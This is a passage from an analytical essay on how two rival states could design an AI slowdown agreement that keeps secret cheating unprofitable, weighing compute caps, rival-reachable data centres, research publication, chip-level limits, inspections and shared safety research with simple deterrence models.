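### Whether a caught violator could reassure its rival

A violator that wants to avoid an attack could try to convince its rival that it won't exploit its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States might do this if it alone obtained powerful AI. Partial reassurance could be enough. In the earlier example, a 20-point shift made an attack worthwhile because the violator was certain to exploit it. If the injured state thought the chance of that was only 10%, its expected loss would be 2 points, below the 3.2-point threshold for attacking. An attack would be worthwhile only if the injured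 state put the chance above about 16%.

The expected loss is also smaller if the injured state is unsure that AI can bring dominance, or that its rival is on course to achieve it. It might expect to catch up, in which case the reassurance has to last only until then.

Two problems make even partial reassurance difficult. First, a state that would face serious consequences for breaking a promise today might face few once it has overwhelming power, because it would have little to fear from sanctions or a damaged reputation. According to the paper, American voters also might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival if the country seemed to gain from it. Second, a leader who sincerely promises restraint may lose office, or may want different things once domination is possible. Most of the measures the paper considers for removing the option to dominate depend on technology that does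 not exist yet.

A state caught cheating starts from a worse position than the one the paper considers, because a good record makes a promise more believable and this state has just secretly broken an agreement.

The violator could still give up part of its advantage. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to transfer some of its new strength to its rival to prevent an attack. In nineteenth-century Europe, a power that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains for this purpose. An AI model is easier to share than territory because the developer keeps its own copy. But the injured state would need to know that it had received the best model, and the violator could hand over one that was six months old.

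## Choosing terms that keep cheating unprofitable

A state that discovers it has been cheated has few good responses, so deterrence depends mostly on what the two states agree beforehand. In the lead model, an agreement can survive a longer delay if secret work is slower, the lead fades faster, or cooperation is worth more. Faster detection and response shorten the delay. The table sorts the main proposals by the quantity each is meant to improve.

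| Quantity | Terms that improve it | What they can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the secret gain | Fewer chips, chips that enforce limits, guarded research | Speed of response, lead decay |
| Lead decay | Published research | Speed of a hidden programme |
| Detection lag | Inspections | Exposure of other secrets |
| Response delay | Idle chips, data centres the rival can destroy | Speed of an open breakout, risk of a first strike |
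| Value of continued cooperation | Shared technology, matched safety research | The leader's advantage |

### Capping compute or letting it grow

A state can hide or divert fewer chips if fewer exist. Scrapping chips slows a cheater more than switching them off, because a state can switch idle chips back on within days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed ban would sacrifice benefits from AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead.

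Plan A would slow progress in algorithms but let compute grow under inspection, partly so that laboratories could use safer but less efficient methods. One co-author puts the chance of a "great future" at 95% if the ten-year slowdown goes as intended. That falls to 50% if the states instead enforce harsh compute caps with no exemption for safety research, and to 20% with no slowdown. These are personal guesses, but they explain why the plan's supporters accept a larger stock of chips.

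The main objection is that the chips would still be there if the agreement collapsed. Forethought, which calls them "dry tinder", expects compute under the plan to grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Using the AI Futures Project's own estimate of how much chips matter, it calculates that an intelligence explosion would then run about 600 times faster, so one that would have taken a year would take about a day.

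Growth in compute also makes secret breaches harder to deter while the agreement lasts. In Gan's model of a pause, compute doubles every six months and the agreement can hold until month 18.9. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement could hold only until month 10.9.

### Data centres within the rival's reach

Plan A is designed to make the new chips easy to destroy. It would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the owner could not defend them against its rival but could wreck them before losing them. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* also mentions kill switches controlled by the rival. If the deal broke down, both states would fall back on smaller "cold storage" stocks of chips, sized to match the balance of power before the deal. Plan A places the sites near the rival on the view that distant ones would be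 more likely to lead to a war over the buildings, or to survive intact.

In the earlier example of an open breakout, a state that took back 40 million chips worked at 63% of the unrestricted pace. It would need about 13 months to gain an eight-month lead over a rival that stood still. If it had only 2 million chips in cold storage, it would work at 14% of the unrestricted pace and need almost five years.

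Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerable data centres could make a crisis worse. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive a first strike. Data centres would not survive one, so each side might seize or destroy them early for fear of losing them. He adds that the AI 2040 plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests.

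A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan points out that radar can show whether missiles are in the air, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A state might also trigger the destruction of both sides' chips for unrelated reasons. If losing the data centres cost the United States 10% of its output and China only 4%, China could gain ground by triggering it.

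The critic also thinks the plan has no way to settle disputes before they reach that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to learn on the job, and the two countries' regulators disagree about its safety. The dispute goes to the two presidents, who bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and invited better designs.

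### Publishing research or guarding it

If lawful laboratories publish their research, the injured state can restart with the best methods known. The violator can also make fewer discoveries that nobody else has, so its lead should fade faster. But publication also gives those methods to the covert programme.

In the lead model, the tolerable lag is proportional to (r + λ)/g, where r is the discount rate, λ the rate at which a lead decays and g the speed of the secret gain. Publishing can raise both λ and g. If it makes a lead halve in one year instead of two, r + λ rises from 0.40 to 0.74 at a 5% discount rate. Publishing is then worthwhile if it speeds up the covert programme by less than 87%. If secret leads never fade, whatever the laboratories publish, publishing only helps the cheater.

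In Gan's model, guarding the leader's research delays the follower more than slowing the growth of the follower's research capacity. Halving the rate at which the leader's methods spread lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3 months. The result depends heavily on Gan's estimate that the follower gets about 80% of its progress from the leader.

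The best argument for openness is that it makes cheating easier to detect. Under what Plan A calls total research transparency, outsiders could read almost any training code that company researchers can read, and run the same experiments. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, contrasts this with METR's recent review of risks at AI companies, in which METR had to link each question to a specific danger in advance and the companies could redact the answers. With full access, reviewers could notice problems they hadn't thought to ask about, and checking compliance would be almost trivial.

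One of the plan's authors estimates that full publication would give the wider world 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions. Isolated inspectors who passed on agreed findings would provide 40%, and the tightest secrecy would provide none. But full publication would also leak the most to a covert programme, giving it 38% of progress compared with 7% under the tightest secrecy.

Publishing would take away most of the value of companies' secrets, and Planned Obsolescence concedes that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The blog predicts that governments will settle for something weaker, based on outside auditors. Publishing would reduce the incentive to make models more capable, since competitors could copy any advance. It would also reduce the incentive to do safety research, and the plan would use subsidies to make up for that. A commenter on *AI 2040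 Plan A* objects that the plan does nothing to slow dangerous research, and notes that nuclear weapons experts face much stricter limits on what they may share.

### Chips that enforce the limits

The two states could also build the limits into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a security processor that sits beside an AI chip, reports what the chip has done and can restrict what it does next. A protective casing would disable the device if someone tampered with it. The processor could block a forbidden training run without waiting for a government to respond.

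Each state would have to trust that the other had not secretly built in a way around the restrictions. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side supply its own processor and that the chip lock whenever the two disagree. They say this might, for example, raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Ideally, a patient international team would design the system from scratch, since commercial designers face lower stakes and tighter deadlines.

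The scheme would also need factory inspections. If someone tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors who took apart one in every thousand finished devices would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of the altered ones. The chance would be 10% for 100 altered devices and almost 100% for 10,000. Sampling would therefore work well against a secret training cluster, which needs many chips, and poorly against the theft of a finished model, which might need only one compromised chip.

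A state could also find a flaw in secret, comply for years, and then use the flaw to unlock all its declared chips on the same day. Inspectors would have no earlier breach to find. Such a flaw is another stock gain, because it keeps its value until someone uses or fixes it. Aarne and Petrie propose giving independent researchers randomly chosen devices to attack, which would help only if they found the flaw too. The two sides would still need a registry of older chips made without the processors, and intelligence agencies to look for secret chips.

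### Inspections that reveal too much

Better inspection shortens the detection lag, but it can make an agreement less attractive, because inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) studies this tradeoff between a state that might secretly arm and a rival that might inspect it.

Their condition for deterring a breach resembles the cartel condition. Suppose that a period of secret work costs k and has a chance x of succeeding, and that inspectors detect a failed attempt with probability τ. Let S be the most the agreement can offer a state for complying, and G what the state would gain from new weapons, both compared with being caught. If delay within the period doesn't matter, the state complies when

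[x + (1 − x)τ]S ≥ xG − k.

The x appears on the left because success also reveals the breach and ends the rewards. With S = 10, G = 40 and k = 0.5, inspectors need an 11% chance of detecting secret work that has a 5% chance of success each period, and a 28% chance if the work has a 10% chance of success. Faster covert progress therefore requires more intrusive inspection.

Inspection also has an upper limit, beyond which the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned to attack than keep the agreement. If monthly visits are enough to deter cheating and only daily visits would make an attack attractive, the two sides can agree on a frequency in between. But if deterring cheating takes daily visits and even weekly visits make an attack attractive, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides.

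Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, even if a cheater could arm quickly and the other side could respond only slowly. With perfect inspection, the other state would see the breach at once and respond as fast as it would have without a deal. This is less reassuring for AI if the agreement itself slows the response, for example by requiring the state to scrap its chips.

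The historical cases support the idea that the need to protect secrets hinders arms control. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had no weapons left to hide, because it thought the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. Governments did agree to limit large warships, because spies could count them without on-site inspections.

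To learn what a data centre is computing, inspectors need access to machines that may also hold military plans and company secrets. Better technology may not solve this problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools such as small satellites and AI can make both monitoring and espionage easier. A War on the Rocks article applies this work to AI and adds that some arms control depends on both sides accepting parity. A state that expects a lasting monopoly may not have that reason to hold back.

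### Staying ready to resume

Idle chips shorten the response delay, but a defector can use them too. A government can also decide in advance what evidence would trigger a restart, keep a research team together and lock its reserve chips behind the rival's seals. These measures do little to speed up a hidden programme, though a team kept ready for a lawful restart could also join an unlawful one.

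The agreement could also let the leader continue a little research. In Gan's model, even a follower racing at full speed would never overtake a leader that always spent just under 1% of its compute on making its systems more capable. The lead would shrink almost to nothing, though, and both states would have to accept that the leader's systems kept improving. Gan also suggests requiring faster detection as compute grows, or scheduling the restart earlier.

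### Sharing technology and safety research

The remaining terms make the agreement more valuable. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stays out of the race. Both benefit because they avoid duplicating discoveries, and the laggard gets technology that the leader has already tested. Such a deal can work even when neither side can fully check the other.

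The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a real-world example of sharing technology in return for restraint. States that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Other causes also contributed to this restraint, including American promises to defend allies. Some scholars think the civilian help has spread knowledge useful for weapons. Sharing AI would carry the same risk, because everything the leader shared would also give a covert programme a better starting point.

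Matched safety research is a cheaper way to make the agreement more valuable. Gan assumes that the follower does as much safety research as the leader while both countries comply. In the simulation, this cuts the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. The same proportional cut would lower the 10% risk assumed in the agreement game to 6.8% and raise the payoff from mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6.

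Breaking out is then less tempting, and each country will pay more for monitoring. The shortest workable response window falls from 6.89 months to 5.44, and the last date on which the agreement can hold moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5. Checking the safety research adds to the cost, but the agreement can still hold until a later date unless monitoring becomes more than 27% more expensive.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because it was calculated by applying a simulated reduction to an invented risk. The model also assumes that safety research never makes AI more capable. But methods that make an AI system follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful, so a state could pass off some forbidden work as safety research.

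### Why collapse may matter more than cheating

One Plan A author thinks the agreement is more likely to collapse openly (about 50% over ten years) than to fail through a covert project (about 20%). The author thinks a collapse would turn out slightly better than a successful covert project, by a factor of about 1.3. Dividing the 50% by 1.3 to account for this gives about 38%, so on these estimates collapse is still almost twice as large a risk.

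The two risks are linked, because a government that expects the agreement to fail has more reason to prepare in secret. A 50% risk over ten years is about 7% a year, which cuts the tolerable lag by more than half in the lead model at a 5% discount rate. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* makes a related argument against a complete and permanent pause, which would probably fall apart within years or decades while the chance of a successful secret project kept rising.

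Critics doubt that the two governments would sign such a deal. Friedman argues that a deal that let Chinese firms catch up would be unacceptable in Washington, while one that preserved the American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Chinese leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they fully control. An American president would need the cooperation of Congress, the courts and private companies. Friedman suggests starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse.

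The critic of the AI Futures Project's Plan A thinks China may see no need for a deal, because it leads the United States in batteries, electricity and robots and may not believe that trailing by about eight months in AI would be disastrous. One of the plan's authors replied that whichever side is behind has more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, the United States would want a deal more. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Friedman, its authors' individual estimates of the chance that it happens range from 3% to 15%.

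### A choice between two packages

Suppose two governments are choosing between two sets of terms. "Cap and guard" scraps most chips and keeps research secret. "Grow and publish" lets compute grow under inspection, publishes research and requires matched safety research. With h as the yearly risk of a collapse, which ends cooperation but not the lead, the longest total delay that each can tolerate is

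L = (C − P)(r + λ)/((r + h)·b·g).

Both packages use a 5% discount rate, a 7% collapse risk and, as before, a benefit of 0.25 a year from each month of lead.

| | Cap and guard | Grow and publish |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden chips | 1 million | 2.5 million, using methods ten times as efficient |
| Months of lead gained per month | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Time for a lead to halve | 5 years | 1 year |
| Yearly value of cooperation over collapse | 2 | 5 |
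| Detection lag plus response delay, months | 24 + 12 = 36 | 24 + 3 = 27 |
| Tolerable delay if leads fade, months | 126 | 249 |
| Tolerable delay if leads never fade, months | 34 | 17 |

The speeds assume that research progress scales with the square root of compute, and that 100 million chips would give full speed. The values of cooperation are based on the plan author's guesses that, compared with no slowdown, Plan A raises the chance of a great future by 75 percentage points and simple caps raise it by 30, a ratio of five to two. The other inputs are invented.

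If leads fade as assumed, both packages easily deter cheating, and the growth package has the wider margin. If the packages were equally valuable, the growth package could tolerate 100 months instead of 249, and the margins would be about the same relative to the time each package needs.

If leads never fade, both packages fail, but the cap fails by only about two months. Cutting its response delay from 12 months to nine would fix it. The two states could fix the growth package only by cutting its total delay from 27 months to under 17 or slowing the covert programme by more than a third.

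The growth package is also more vulnerable to an open breakout. A state that seized 40 million declared chips and used the efficient methods the agreement had banned would gain two months of lead each month. If leads never faded, the agreement could tolerate a response delay of about four months, slightly more than the three months it needs. If compute then quadrupled in a year, the tolerable delay would fall to two months and the agreement would fail.

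Under the cap, a state that seized 4 million chips would gain 0.2 months of lead each month. The agreement could tolerate a delay of 17 months, and it needs to tolerate only 12. If the two governments think leads fade within a few years, they should choose growth, with a reliable way to disable the declared chips. If they don't know how long leads last, they should choose the cap and prepare the restart in advance.
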